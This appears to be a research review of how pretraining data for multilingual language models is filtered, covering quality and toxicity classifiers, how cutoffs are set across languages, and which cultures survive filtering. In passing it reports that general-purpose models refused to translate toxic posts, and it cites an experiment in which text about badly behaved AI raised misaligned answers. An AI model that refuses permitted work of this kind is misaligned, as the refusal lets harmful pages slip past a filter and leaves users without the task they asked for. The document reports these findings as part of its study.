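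### Benchmark results with 10% of each language

Sabolčec and colleagues compared their transferred classifiers with earlier methods at three model sizes. Every classifier kept the best 10% of each language it covered. The table gives average percentage accuracy across nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding.

| How the training data was selected | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
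|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| Separate classifier per language (FineWeb2-HQ) | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| One multilingual classifier trained on good examples | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
| Transferred FineWeb-Edu scores | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Transferred DCLM scores | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

All four kinds of classifier improve on unfiltered data, and their results mostly differ by a few tenths of a point. The gains shrink from between two and three points in the smallest model to half a point or less in the largest. However, the smallest model trained on filtered data throughout, while the largest trained on it only in a final phase of 63 billion tokens, after 9.5 trillion tokens of earlier training. The smaller gains therefore don't necessarily mean that filtering matters less for large models.

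FineWeb2-HQ is also at a disadvantage in the largest model because it covers only 20 languages, and the researchers filled in the others with unfiltered FineWeb2 pages. For a developer with hundreds of languages, a single classifier that ranks pages well in all of them is more practical than hundreds of separate ones, and these results suggest that using one reduces accuracy only a little, if at all.

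In the smallest models, filtering with a classifier trained only on English scores clearly beat using unfiltered data across English and 20 other languages, and training the classifier on all 21 added only a slight gain. At the largest size, the English-only classifier did worse than the 21-language one on a test of cultural knowledge. Its gains over unfiltered data depend on the per-language cutoff. An English-only classifier probably scores most other languages too low, but keeping 10% of each language stops those low scores from reducing their share of the corpus. With a global cutoff, the same classifier might have produced a mostly English corpus.

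None of the experiments compares per-language cutoffs with a global one. Sabolčec and colleagues used a 10% quantile cutoff for every filtered dataset, and Ali and colleagues varied only the strictness. The retention tests in French, Spanish and Arabic used one language at a time. Within a single language, keeping any given share of pages amounts to setting a minimum score, so the two kinds of cutoff are equivalent. Messmer and colleagues' classifiers have no common scale on which to set a global cutoff.

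A direct comparison of global and per-language cutoffs would train two multilingual models on pages from the same collection, scored by the same classifier. One model would train on all pages above a single minimum score, and the other on the top-scoring share of pages in each language. Both would need the same number of tokens and the same mix of languages, because a global cutoff can also change how much of each language a model trains on. The benchmarks would have to include languages outside the classifier's training set, where the score offset is probably largest. The two models could have the same average benchmark results on English and 20 large languages even if the global cutoff had removed nearly all the text in a small language.

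## Setting cutoffs for toxicity and other value scores

Toxicity filters tend to remove much less text than quality filters, so a small change in the cutoff can determine whether most of the removed pages are harmful or harmless. The team behind Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, has published enough detail to trace its toxicity filter from the labels to the cutoff. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the training of two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Most of the non-English text comes from FineWeb2.

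### The Apertus filter

The researchers trained separate toxicity classifiers for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the labelled texts came from the *Toxicity of the Commons* project, which rates texts for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias about ability, and violence and abuse. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexuality-related toxicity.

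Toxic examples were scarce, so the researchers counted any text with a total score above zero as toxic. A text with one mildly prejudiced remark therefore got the same label as a call for violence. A classifier trained on such labels estimates how likely a text is to contain any harm, so its highest scores go to the most recognisable cases, which may not be the worst.

Harmless examples still outnumbered toxic ones, so the researchers dropped some harmless ones to make the numbers equal. Each classifier, like JQL's, is a small network that scores the output of an embedding model. The researchers kept the version of each classifier that was most accurate on a held-out tenth of the balanced examples. They then scored the web pages and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language, a quantile cutoff.

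### Nine classifiers with nine scales

A global cutoff, such as a score of 0.9, would compare scores from nine differently trained models. These scores are not on a common scale, and the Chinese model was trained partly on a different kind of label. The separate quality classifiers behind FineWeb2-HQ also lack a common scale.

The balanced training sets cause another problem, which would remain even if all nine classifiers were equally good. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in a balanced set are toxic. Harmful pages are much rarer on the web, so the same score there means a lower chance of harm. If s is the score and h is the share of a language's pages that are harmful, then

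odds that a page is harmful = s / (1 − s) × h / (1 − h).

For a score of 0.9, the first part is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In a language where 1% of pages are harmful, the odds that a page with this score is harmful are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. In a language where 12% are harmful, the probability is 55%. A cutoff of 0.9 would therefore remove pages with this score that are mostly harmless in the first language and mostly harmful in the second. The calculation assumes that the training examples resemble web pages, which is doubtful because *Toxicity of the Commons* drew on public-domain documents, many of them historical.

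Hernández-Cano and colleagues avoided comparing scores between classifiers by removing the top 5%. But the right share to remove also depends on h, and they used the same share for all nine languages.

### Pages that the filter never scored

The toxicity filter covered nine of the 1,811 languages. The researchers also used FineWeb2-HQ, which covers 20 languages, so a dozen languages, including Russian, got a quality filter but no toxicity filter of their own. Languages beyond those 20 got neither. Their pages had passed FineWeb2's blocklist of adult sites, but no filter had checked them for hatred or abuse.

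The filter also covered only part of the English data. The researchers did not apply it to code, mathematics or two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because they considered these already filtered for a narrow subject or educational content. The two English collections are a large part of the training data. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first stage of training, which lasted 5 trillion tokens for the larger model, and DCLM-Edu replaced the other English web collections near the end. An educational filter probably removes most insults and pornography, but it seems less reliable at removing a well-organised article on racial hierarchy, which can read like a textbook.

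Leaving a language unfiltered isn't always worse than filtering it. Without labelled examples, a developer would have to rely on an untested classifier, and removing 5% of a small language's pages with a poor classifier could do more harm than good. The Apertus experiments do not isolate how removing toxic pages affected the models, because the researchers compared data mixtures with either none or all of the compliance filters, including the toxicity filter.

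### What removing an equal share costs

Suppose two languages have 100,000 pages each and a classifier ranks every harmful page above every harmless one. A filter that removes the highest-ranked 5% of pages in each language removes 5,000 from each. If 1% of the first language's pages are harmful, the filter removes all 1,000 of them along with 4,000 harmless pages, so 80% of what it removes is harmless. If 12% of the second language's pages are harmful, the filter removes only 5,000 of the 12,000 harmful pages, and the other 7,000 make up about 7.4% of the 95,000 pages that remain.

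For a removed share q and a harmful share h,

harmless share of removed pages = (q − h) / q, if h is smaller than q

harmful share of remaining pages = (h − q) / (1 − q), if h is larger than q.

The rule removes exactly the right pages only where h happens to be 5%.

Real classifiers also score some harmless texts above toxic ones. The table therefore adds a classifier that, like the one in *Omnilingual MT*, ranks a toxic text above a harmless one 86% of the time. Its scores are assumed to be normally distributed among toxic pages and among harmless pages, with the same spread in both groups.

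| Harmful pages in the language | Ranking | Harmless share of removed pages | Harmful pages caught | Harmful share of remaining pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Perfect | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 86% accurate | 91% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 12% | Perfect | 0% | 42% | 7.4% |
| 12% | 86% accurate | 32% | 28% | 9.0% |

In the cleaner language, the filter removes only 4% to 5% of the harmless pages. This is a small loss of volume, but it falls on the harmless pages that look most toxic, such as court reports that quote threats, histories of genocide and advice on sexual health. In the English audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a word list flagged sentences about transgender people far more often than others, which suggests that the filter would remove much more than 5% of the pages about some groups.

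### A global cutoff on unequal scores

A global cutoff rightly removes more pages from a language with more harmful text, provided that scores mean the same thing in every language. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1 in 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models. Jigsaw will close the API on 31 December 2026.

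*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) scored 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English machine translations for toxicity. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation. With Jigsaw's recommended cutoff of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. The difference is this large because few tweets score near 0.7, so a small shift pushes a large proportion of them over the cutoff. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations.

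Machine translation could have softened the German tweets by leaving out swearwords, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain few insults in any language, also scored higher in German. The offset was largest for the tweets with the highest German scores, partly because picking tweets for high German scores also picks those where chance errors raised the score. Their gap to English would look larger even if the true offset were constant.

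Toxicity scores can also be lower in another language than in English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A cutoff of 0.7 would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

A quantile cutoff would keep a filter from removing nearly all the German pages in a corpus because of a uniform offset in their scores, but it could not correct errors in how those pages are ranked. The ten most common exact scores made up more than 10% of all German results, and Nogara and colleagues take this as a sign of a fault in the model. When thousands of pages share one score, the 95th percentile may fall among them, and the filter has to keep or remove the whole group.

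The same cutoff on a commercial service may flag different texts over time. Jigsaw retrained its model without publishing versions, and Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of English prompts, the number above the toxicity cutoff fell by 49%. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so it would have missed abuse further down a web page unless the developer had split the page.

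### Calibrating on harmless sentences

Anchored cutoffs correct for an offset while still removing more pages from languages that have more harmful ones. Alastruey and colleagues used this approach to check whether their translation systems add toxicity. Their anchors were the sentences in BOUQuET, a harmless set that professionals wrote and translated into many languages.

The researchers first converted each score p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. For each language, they averaged the logits of the harmless sentences and subtracted that average from all the other logits in that language. They then subtracted each original sentence's corrected logit from that of its translation.

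Suppose harmless sentences have an average logit of −5 in English and −4 in another language. An English sentence has a logit of −3 and its translation has a logit of −1.5, a raw increase of 1.5. Subtracting each language's average gives 2 for the English sentence and 2.5 for the translation, so the corrected increase is only 0.5.

The researchers set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of these increases among the harmless sentences, separately for each pair of source and target languages, so about 5% of harmless translations exceed it. In addition to this anchored cutoff, the system applies a global one and flags a translation only if its uncorrected score is also above 0.20. In the example, a logit of −1.5 corresponds to a score of 0.18, so the system would not flag the translation, however large the increase. With both cutoffs, the flagging rate was below 1.5% for every translation system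 tested, across 207 languages.

Apertus removes 5% of all pages, whereas Omnilingual MT allows 5% of harmless texts to be wrongly flagged. With the imperfect classifier from the table, a 5% error rate on harmless pages would remove 5.4% of pages in the language with 1% harmful text and 9.8% in the language with 12%. It would catch 45% of harmful pages in both languages. In the second, 7.3% of the remaining pages would be harmful, compared with 9.0% under equal shares. But every language would lose one in twenty of its harmless pages. For FineWeb2's 1.2 million Swahili documents, that could be as many as 60,000, so a developer might prefer a lower error rate.

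A filter with the same error rate on harmless text in every language can still catch different shares of harmful text. Alastruey and colleagues' classifier ranks a toxic sentence above a harmless one 97% of the time in its best language and 66% in its worst. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, cutoffs that wrongly flag 5% of harmless text in each language would catch about 85% of toxic text in the best language and 15% in the worst.

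Harmless anchors also don't directly measure scores at the toxic end of the scale. The Hindi insult that scored 0.10 is 5.7 logits below its English equivalent. If harmless Hindi and English sentences had the same average score, the correction would be zero and the insult would still pass. Detecting that kind of offset requires toxic anchors as well.

Alastruey and colleagues' test results hint that their classifier has offsets between languages. Its ranking accuracy averages 0.860 within languages but is 0.845 when they pool all the sentences, which means also ranking toxic sentences in one language against harmless ones in others. An offset would cause such a drop. A version trained only on English and Spanish drops further, from 0.821 to 0.793, which fits the lower quality scores that Sabolčec and colleagues found in unseen languages. The evidence is weak because English and Spanish make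 up over a third of the pooled sentences, and the classifier's accuracy in those two languages may differ from the average.

A developer could use only the subtraction of each language's average on pretraining data, because a web page has no original to compare it with. BOUQuET covers 275 languages, which leaves more than 1,500 of FineWeb2's languages without a baseline. For language pairs without baselines, Alastruey and colleagues use uncorrected logits and a global cutoff. In a web filter, that fallback would apply to the languages in which the classifier has been trained and tested least.

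### The Bible as a baseline

The translation project *No Language Left Behind* tried a simpler calibration in 2022. Its team compiled lists of toxic words and phrases in 200 languages, then measured how often the entries occurred in the project's training data. The lists ranged from 36 entries to 6,078. Czech had 2,534, because Czech words have many grammatical forms. A longer list produces more matches in equally clean text, so the raw rates were not comparable across languages.

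The team corrected for this by subtracting the rate for the Bible in the same language. They chose the Bible because it exists in many languages and its content and toxicity should be fairly consistent across them. If a list matched 0.9% of a corpus and 0.6% of the Bible, the calibrated rate would be 0.3%. Languages without a Bible in the collection kept their raw rates. The correction is rough, since biblical prose contains few of the everyday words that double as modern slang insults. The team used the calibrated rates to compare corpora, not to remove text.

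Applying one simple rule to every language's word list can also give unequal results. The team tested the lists on labelled English comments and their machine translations, counting a comment as toxic if it contained at least one listed item. The rule caught 71% of the toxic comments in English and 64% in French, but only 23% on average across the languages with reasonably good translations. Some of the shortfall may come from translations that lost the toxic words, and some from scripts in which the program had trouble separating words.

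The team removed sentence pairs in which one side had several more toxic items than the other. They kept pairs with toxic words on both sides, because a model never trained on such words cannot translate them correctly, even in harmless uses. This method, like Alastruey and colleagues', compares a sentence with its translation, which a pretraining filter cannot do for ordinary web pages.

### Translating before classifying

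A developer could avoid separate scales by translating every page into English and using one English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this in 17 languages on human-labelled comments and social media posts. It compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that worked directly on the original text.

Translating text before classifying it outperformed classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, as is usual for a web filter. When the direct classifier had been trained on data from the same source as the test, translation did better in only 3 of 7 languages. The comparison somewhat favours translation because the researchers picked the best result from several translators as well as several classifiers. With one fixed classifier, translation still did better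 in 12 of 16 languages, although the researchers again chose the best translator for each.

The advantage grew with the amount of text in a language and the quality of the translations. Translation therefore helps least in the small languages that most lack classifiers of their own. General-purpose language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. In a filter, a refusal could let the worst pages through, because an English classifier would score the model's apology instead of the page. Further training on translation examples removed the refusals in every case the researchers checked by hand.

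These results concern rankings within a language, so they do not test any cutoff. Yao and colleagues' voice-assistant test suggests that translating into English also reduces offsets, though perhaps less for toxicity. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn that translation can introduce or hide toxic content, and that errors are especially likely with dialect and mixed-language text.

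Translating billions of pages would be expensive. Sabolčec and colleagues' method for quality scores would be cheaper because it needs translations of only a small sample. But if those translations systematically soften the original text, the resulting classifier would learn that softening.

### Ethics, political stance and depictions of AI

No published pretraining filter appears to set cutoffs across several languages for ethics, political stance or depictions of AI, so the closest evidence comes from toxicity filters. These traits could be harder to filter than toxicity, because languages may really differ on them without that being a reason to remove any text.

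*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measures stance in training documents without filtering them. The researchers matched documents to policy issues and had two people label a sample. Support for a restrictive migration policy counts as right-wing, for example, and support for a larger welfare state counts as left-wing. If a developer turned such labels into a score and removed the most extreme documents, a global cutoff would apply the same political centre to every country. A mainstream position in one country could then count as extreme because it is rare elsewhere. A quantile cutoff set for each language would use that language's own centre, but it could keep a document in one language and remove a faithful translation of it in another.

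To filter depictions of AI, a developer would need a version of Tice and colleagues' English blocklist for each language, and longer lists would remove more text, as with the toxicity lists. The cutoff may matter less than what the developer adds to the data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI helped more than filtering did, while adding a similar amount of text about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%. If this holds in other languages, a developer could add documents about well-behaved AI in languages with little text instead of removing some of that text.

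### When readers judge the same text differently

Translations make good anchors for educational value because a clear lesson on fractions is about as educational in Swahili as in English. Toxicity depends more on the reader. A joke about a prophet or a monarch can be mild in one country and deeply offensive in another, even when the translation is perfect.

Suppose a set of texts scores 0.6 logits higher in translation than in English. If readers of both languages find the texts equally offensive, the developer should subtract the full 0.6 from scores in the translations' language. If readers of the translations find them more offensive, some of the difference is correct, and subtracting all of it would keep pages that those readers consider harmful. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the difference is classifier error.

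*IndicGuard* (2026) used Google Translate to translate English safety examples into ten South Asian languages, for a model that screens chatbot conversations. It kept the original safety labels on the assumption that they still applied after translation, even though the examples included material on religion, caste and regional norms. A Tamil reader who has lived with caste may judge a remark about it differently from the English reader who labelled it.

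*No Language Left Behind* found that some English insults had no clear equivalent in other languages, and that other languages had toxic terms with no English equivalent. It let translators add about forty items of their own to each language's list of toxic terms. Few professional translators were available for small languages, so a list could reflect one person's outlook.

Developers can instead ask speakers of each language to label the same texts and fit the cutoff to their labels, but speakers disagree. If most raters mark a report about a same-sex wedding as offensive, a cutoff fitted to the majority could remove what gay speakers of the language write about their own lives. A cutoff anchored to English labels might keep those pages, but it would apply outsiders' norms. Hartmann and colleagues recommend defining toxicity with the affected communities and recording systematic disagreement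 between groups so that an average does not hide it, though the developer still has to choose whose judgement sets the cutoff.

Texts that speakers of two languages judge alike, such as direct threats and weather reports, can help measure the classifier's error separately from disagreement over norms. These texts tend to score near the ends of the scale, but the offset between the two languages' scores matters most near the cutoff, where readers are more likely to disagree.

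## Which languages and cultures remain after filtering

Filtering can keep a language in the corpus but remove most of the topics its speakers write about. To judge a cutoff's effect, a developer needs to check whether the language has usable text left, how large its share of the corpus is, and whose subjects and views the remaining pages cover.

| How the developer selects pages | Does the language survive? | Does its share hold? | Does its mix of subjects and views hold? |
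|---|---|---|---|
| Global cutoff | Only if some of its pages score high enough | No | No |
| Quantile cutoff, same percentage everywhere | Yes, unless it has very few pages | Yes, counted in documents | No |
| Anchored cutoff | Yes, if it has good pages | No, the share depends on quality | Only as far as the anchors cover its dialects and subjects |
| Random sample, same percentage everywhere | Yes, unless it has very few pages | Yes, counted in documents | Roughly |

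Random sampling uses no score, but it belongs in the comparison because the developers of Apertus used it for most of their languages.

### Small languages and the Bible

A quantile cutoff guarantees each language a percentage of its own documents, but a language that starts with very few will have even fewer after filtering. In FineWeb2, 1,226 of the 1,868 language-script pairs have more than 100 documents. Keeping the top 10% of each of the other 642 would leave at most ten documents per pair.

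Many of these small corpora also have a very narrow range of sources. Penedo and colleagues looked through the corpora for more than 500 languages by hand and noticed that many consisted almost entirely of text from the Bible or Wikipedia. They then found the websites that supplied the most documents across small languages and marked the ones connected with either source. In 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, more than half of the documents come from these marked sites, mostly the Bible-related ones. The count is approximate because the list of about forty religious sites includes those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints, which publish a good deal besides scripture, and probably misses some smaller Bible sites.

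Religious text is common in the filtered data for many languages, partly because those languages have little else online. Penedo and colleagues also attribute this to the language identifier, whose only clean training text for many languages was a Bible translation. A classifier trained on scripture may give a page about football in the same language a low score or the wrong label. A lower cutoff could recover the page with the low score but not the mislabelled one. The wordlists that FineWeb2 uses to check doubtful languages come from the same training text, so they probably favour religious vocabulary too.

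A model can learn grammar and a large vocabulary from a New Testament translation, but very little about what the language's speakers eat or argue about today. No cutoff can recover text on those subjects that the crawl or the language identifier missed.

A quality classifier could make the imbalance worse. In an experiment from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, a French psalm ranked 332,619,231st among French pages with a French classifier and 82,936th with one trained on other Romance languages. FineWeb2 has about 360 million French documents, so the psalm went from far below a top-10% cutoff to far above it. This is only one page, which the researchers chose for its extreme change in rank. But if classifiers also overrate scripture in small languages they were not trained on, keeping the top 10% would leave those languages with an even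 larger proportion of Bible text.

The number of languages in a corpus can also overstate how many communities it represents. FineWeb2 has more text labelled Middle High German (3.41 gigabytes), which died out around 1500, than Swahili (3.08 gigabytes). The Middle High German text runs to about half a billion words, which seems far too many for surviving medieval texts, so much of it is presumably mislabelled. Another 2.4 million documents are labelled Moroccan Arabic, but native speakers who checked a sample found that only 4% were in that language. If that rate holds for the whole set, only about 98,000 documents are in Moroccan Arabic.

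### How Apertus kept its proportions

The Apertus developers had quality scores for only 20 large languages. In those languages, they used the best-scoring 33% of documents for most of training and the best 10% in the last two stages. From the remaining languages, they took a random 33% of FineWeb2's documents, and later a random 10%.

This keeps the proportions steady whatever the scores are. If language L has n(L) documents and the developer keeps a share r of every language, then

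new share of L = r × n(L) / (r × total documents) = n(L) / total documents.

The r cancels out, so L's share of documents is the same whether a classifier or chance picked them. Token shares can still shift a little, because high-scoring pages may be longer or shorter than average.

The 20 largest languages in FineWeb2 have about 88% of its documents. If the developers had filtered only those languages, keeping 10% of their documents, the smaller languages' share of documents would have risen from 12% to more than half.

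But the random sampling puts the smaller languages at a disadvantage. The large languages lose the 90% of their pages that a classifier ranked lowest, while Swahili loses a random 90%, so a good Swahili news report is no more likely to be kept than a page of advertising. Each language's share of the data stays the same, but the gap in average quality between large and small languages probably widens. A classifier that covers more languages, like the one Sabolčec and colleagues trained on English and a hundred others, would let a developer choose Swahili's 10% by score.

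Some of the discarded text would have fitted into the training budget. Based on the token counts that the Apertus developers published, the 70-billion-parameter model went through its 33% selection about 1.3 times before the switch to 10%. If the random sample stayed the same, the model was trained on some small-language pages twice and on two-thirds of them not at all. The developers could have replaced the repeats with discarded pages without changing any language's share.

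One advantage of random sampling over a classifier is that it roughly preserves the mix of content within a language. If 3% of a language's pages are about fishing, about 3% of a large random sample will be too. A classifier might keep more of the fishing pages or hardly any.

Apertus preserved the language proportions of FineWeb2, where Russian has about 580 times as many documents as Swahili. Keeping those proportions also keeps any imbalance that earlier filters caused.

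### Tests of regional knowledge

Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether a classifier whose standards come from English would select text with less local knowledge. They compared three classifiers. The first was trained on good examples in more than a hundred languages, so it serves as the native baseline. The second, their adapted classifier, predicts English educational scores. The third was trained to predict the same scores from English text alone.

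The researchers used each classifier to select training data for separate one-billion-parameter models in four languages. They tested the models on INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions that require regional knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Classifier | Chinese | Japanese | French | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native baseline | 35.8 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
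| Adapted from English | 33.6 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| English text only | 35.4 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 35.3 |

None of the classifiers is consistently better. INCLUDE has between 419 and 551 questions in each of these languages, so each score has a standard error of a little over two points. The largest gap between the adapted and English-only classifiers, 3.8 points in French, amounts to 16 questions. These results make a large loss of regional knowledge unlikely, but a loss of a point or two could easily go undetected.

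The comparison should slightly favour the native baseline, because its classifier had INCLUDE questions among its examples of good text. If the classifier selects pages that resemble the test, its selection may include more pages that help with it. The effect is probably tiny, since French had 419 INCLUDE questions in a pool of more than four million good examples.

Sabolčec and colleagues tested larger models on the easy version of *CulturalBench* (2024), which has 1,696 multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on data selected by each classifier. Its average score rose from 57.6% before this last phase of training to 61.4% with the native baseline, 61.6% with the adapted classifier and 59.3% with the English-only one.

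The English-only classifier's deficit of 2.3 points could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points if every question counts equally. But the deficit may also be real, since a classifier that had seen only English could plausibly be worse at recognising valuable pages about life outside English-speaking countries.

The scores for single countries are much less reliable. The researchers published percentages for four countries, and the table shows the smallest number of questions that could produce each percentage.

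| Classifier | China | Japan | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last phase | 29 of 59 | 36 of 53 | 9 of 14 | 10 of 25 |
| Native baseline | 32 of 59 | 42 of 53 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 25 |
| Adapted from English | 34 of 59 | 38 of 53 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 25 |
| English text only | 31 of 59 | 39 of 53 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 25 |

The native baseline's French score is 64.3% and the adapted classifier's is 57.1%. These percentages fit 9 and 8 correct answers out of 14, or 18 and 16 out of 28, so the gap may be only one or two questions. That difference is too small to show that the adapted classifier removes French culture.

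CulturalBench takes its correct answers from majority votes, so it tests a model on a country's majority customs. A filter could remove everything written by a religious minority without lowering the score. The questions are in English, and a model could have learned the answers about Japan from English pages without training on any Japanese text.

### What these tests leave open

All three classifiers kept the top 10% of each language, so the results don't show how a global cutoff would perform. The tables also include no model trained on unfiltered text for the same length of time, so they can't show whether filtering itself reduces cultural knowledge. Another of the researchers' experiments gives better evidence on that question. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% on INCLUDE after training on unfiltered pages and between 37.8% and 38.6% after training on filtered ones. Filtering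 made almost no difference to its regional knowledge, at least over the short final phase of training.

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier to other languages doesn't inherently introduce cultural bias, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. They describe the instructions used to produce the English educational scores as culture-neutral, but those instructions award points to a page that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". A recipe or a grandmother's account of a famine may teach a reader a lot about a culture and still score poorly under them in every language.

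In one published example, a language model acting as a judge gave 3 out of 5 to a Danish page about a flowering shrub. The page appears to be a machine translation from English, since an English possessive ending is still attached to a Danish noun and the judge's explanation mentions American climate zones. Keeping pages like this helps maintain Danish's share of a corpus, but a model trained on them learns about gardening in the United States.

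The test of whether scores stay consistent across languages has a similar gap. Its artificial encyclopedia articles covered the same subjects, including Marie Curie, Minecraft and the Great Wall of China, in all eight languages. None of the titles named a Basque, Kazakh or Assamese person or place, although the test included all three languages. The test therefore shows how the classifier scores a Basque article about Paris, but not how it scores one about a Basque village.

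A looser cutoff may preserve more regional knowledge. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compared keeping 10% and 15% of pages in three languages, and the number of correct INCLUDE answers was higher at 15% in all three.

| Language | Correct with 10% kept | Correct with 15% kept | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 177 | 198 | 419 |
| Spanish | 214 | 222 | 550 |
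| Chinese | 193 | 206 | 545 |

The combined gain is 42 answers out of 1,514, or 2.8 points, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Meanwhile, the Chinese average over all benchmarks fell slightly, from 42.4% to 42.1%. A developer who tuned the Chinese cutoff on the overall average would choose 10%, while one who cared mainly about regional knowledge would choose 15%.

In Arabic, a model trained on unfiltered pages answered 167 of 552 INCLUDE questions correctly. Filtering the pages with a classifier trained only on Arabic lowered the score to 148, even though the filter kept 56% of the pages. A multilingual classifier that kept the same share of pages gave a score of 168. Retraining the Arabic classifier on a different random sample of examples gave 157, so nearly half of the apparent loss could come from the choice of sample.

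### A language is not a culture

FineWeb2 treats Spanish as one language with 441 million documents. About twenty countries have Spanish as an official language, and filtering with a single cutoff ranks all their pages together. A per-language cutoff therefore acts as a global cutoff across the countries, dialects and social groups within a language, and it can cause the same kind of loss.

Suppose that 90% of the pages in a language come from country A and 10% from country B. Each country's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because the classifier was trained on A's newspapers as examples of good writing. A filter that keeps the top 10% of each language would set this language's cutoff about 1.25 standard deviations above A's average. It would keep 10.7% of A's pages and 4% of B's, so B's share of the language would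 fall from 10% to about 4%. The language would keep exactly its old share of the corpus, so a developer who checks only the totals by language would miss the drop in B's share.

Which groups a cutoff protects depends on how the corpus divides its text. FineWeb2 separates Uzbek in Cyrillic script (1.36 million documents) from Uzbek in Latin script (1.23 million), so keeping 10% of each preserves the ratio between them. It also separates the two written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål (38.1 million documents) and Nynorsk (1.2 million). A single Norwegian cutoff could remove most of the Nynorsk if the classifier scored Bokmål higher. FineWeb2 does not separate Mexican pages from Spanish or Argentinian ones.

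FineWeb2 separates Arabic by variety, with 853,000 documents in Egyptian Arabic and 62 million in Standard Arabic. Per-language cutoffs therefore protect speakers of a variety only when they write in it. The filter ranks a blog in Egyptian Arabic against other Egyptian Arabic pages if the language identifier labels it correctly, but it ranks an Egyptian newspaper in Standard Arabic against papers from Morocco, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. If the classifier gives higher scores to the formal style of one country's press, the top 10% of Standard Arabic will overrepresent that style.

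Even labels that look national can be misleading. FineWeb2 has 21.2 million documents labelled Bosnian and 6.2 million labelled Croatian, although Croatia has more people than Bosnia and Herzegovina. The classifier probably labels many Croatian pages, and Serbian pages in Latin letters, as Bosnian. Keeping 10% of the documents under each label would preserve the ratio between them, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much text each country contributed.

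A developer could set a cutoff for each country using web address endings such as ".mx" or ".ar". This would miss the many sites with addresses ending in ".com", and it would still rank pages from a country's different regions and classes against each other. Smaller groups also have fewer pages from which to estimate a cutoff. At some point the developer has to stop dividing and apply one standard within each group.

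### Which French pages rise and fall

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* includes examples of French pages whose rank changed greatly under a different classifier. The researchers picked these from the most extreme changes, so the examples don't show how often large changes occur.

Some of the changes are plain improvements. The French classifier ranked an online shop's page with an empty basket and a list of brands about 6 millionth, well inside the top 10%, while a classifier trained on Nordic languages ranked it about 321 millionth. Another page, which consisted of fluent nonsense such as a phrase about having "a bottle of life", scored 0.996 with the French classifier and 0.02 with a multilingual one. When the researchers generated 10,000 such nonsense texts in each of three languages, the multilingual classifier's advantage was clear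 in French, much smaller in Spanish and absent in Chinese.

Other changes have more to do with style. A short essay on whether poetry is an escape from reality has sections labelled introduction, thesis, antithesis and conclusion. It scored 0.13 with the French classifier and 0.999 with the multilingual one, and the researchers suggest that the multilingual classifier had learned to recognise these academic labels. An equally thoughtful essay without them might score lower. The labelled essay would probably have passed a top-10% cutoff with the French classifier too, since that cutoff was only about 0.045.

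The classifier trained on other Romance languages, which moved the psalm up, moved a French news item down by more than 304 million places, far outside the top 10%. The item was about a French sprinter reaching the semi-finals of the 200 metres at the world championships in Moscow. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifier prefers encyclopedic text to everyday reporting. A lot of what people in a country talk about during a given week reaches the web only as news of this kind, although a model doesn't need this item to learn the rules of athletics.

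Filters don't always remove local writing. A page about a small park in Paris begins with tables of opening hours and ends with Twitter names. In between, it describes how two villages merged in 1849 and why the gardeners planted a purple beech. The French classifier ranked the page about 328 millionth, but the Nordic classifier ranked it about 8 millionth, which would be high enough to keep it.

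The researchers also trained some classifiers directly to reject some kinds of local text. They took pages that had scored between the median and the top quarter in a first round and used them as negative examples to train a new classifier, which was meant to separate informative pages from merely well-written ones. Their published example is a set of notices from French schools named after Leonardo da Vinci, about pupils collecting newspapers, the nursery school's 118 children and extra help for those who are struggling. The researchers consider the notices a useful negative example because the French is correct but the content is "hyper-local, administrative, and transient".

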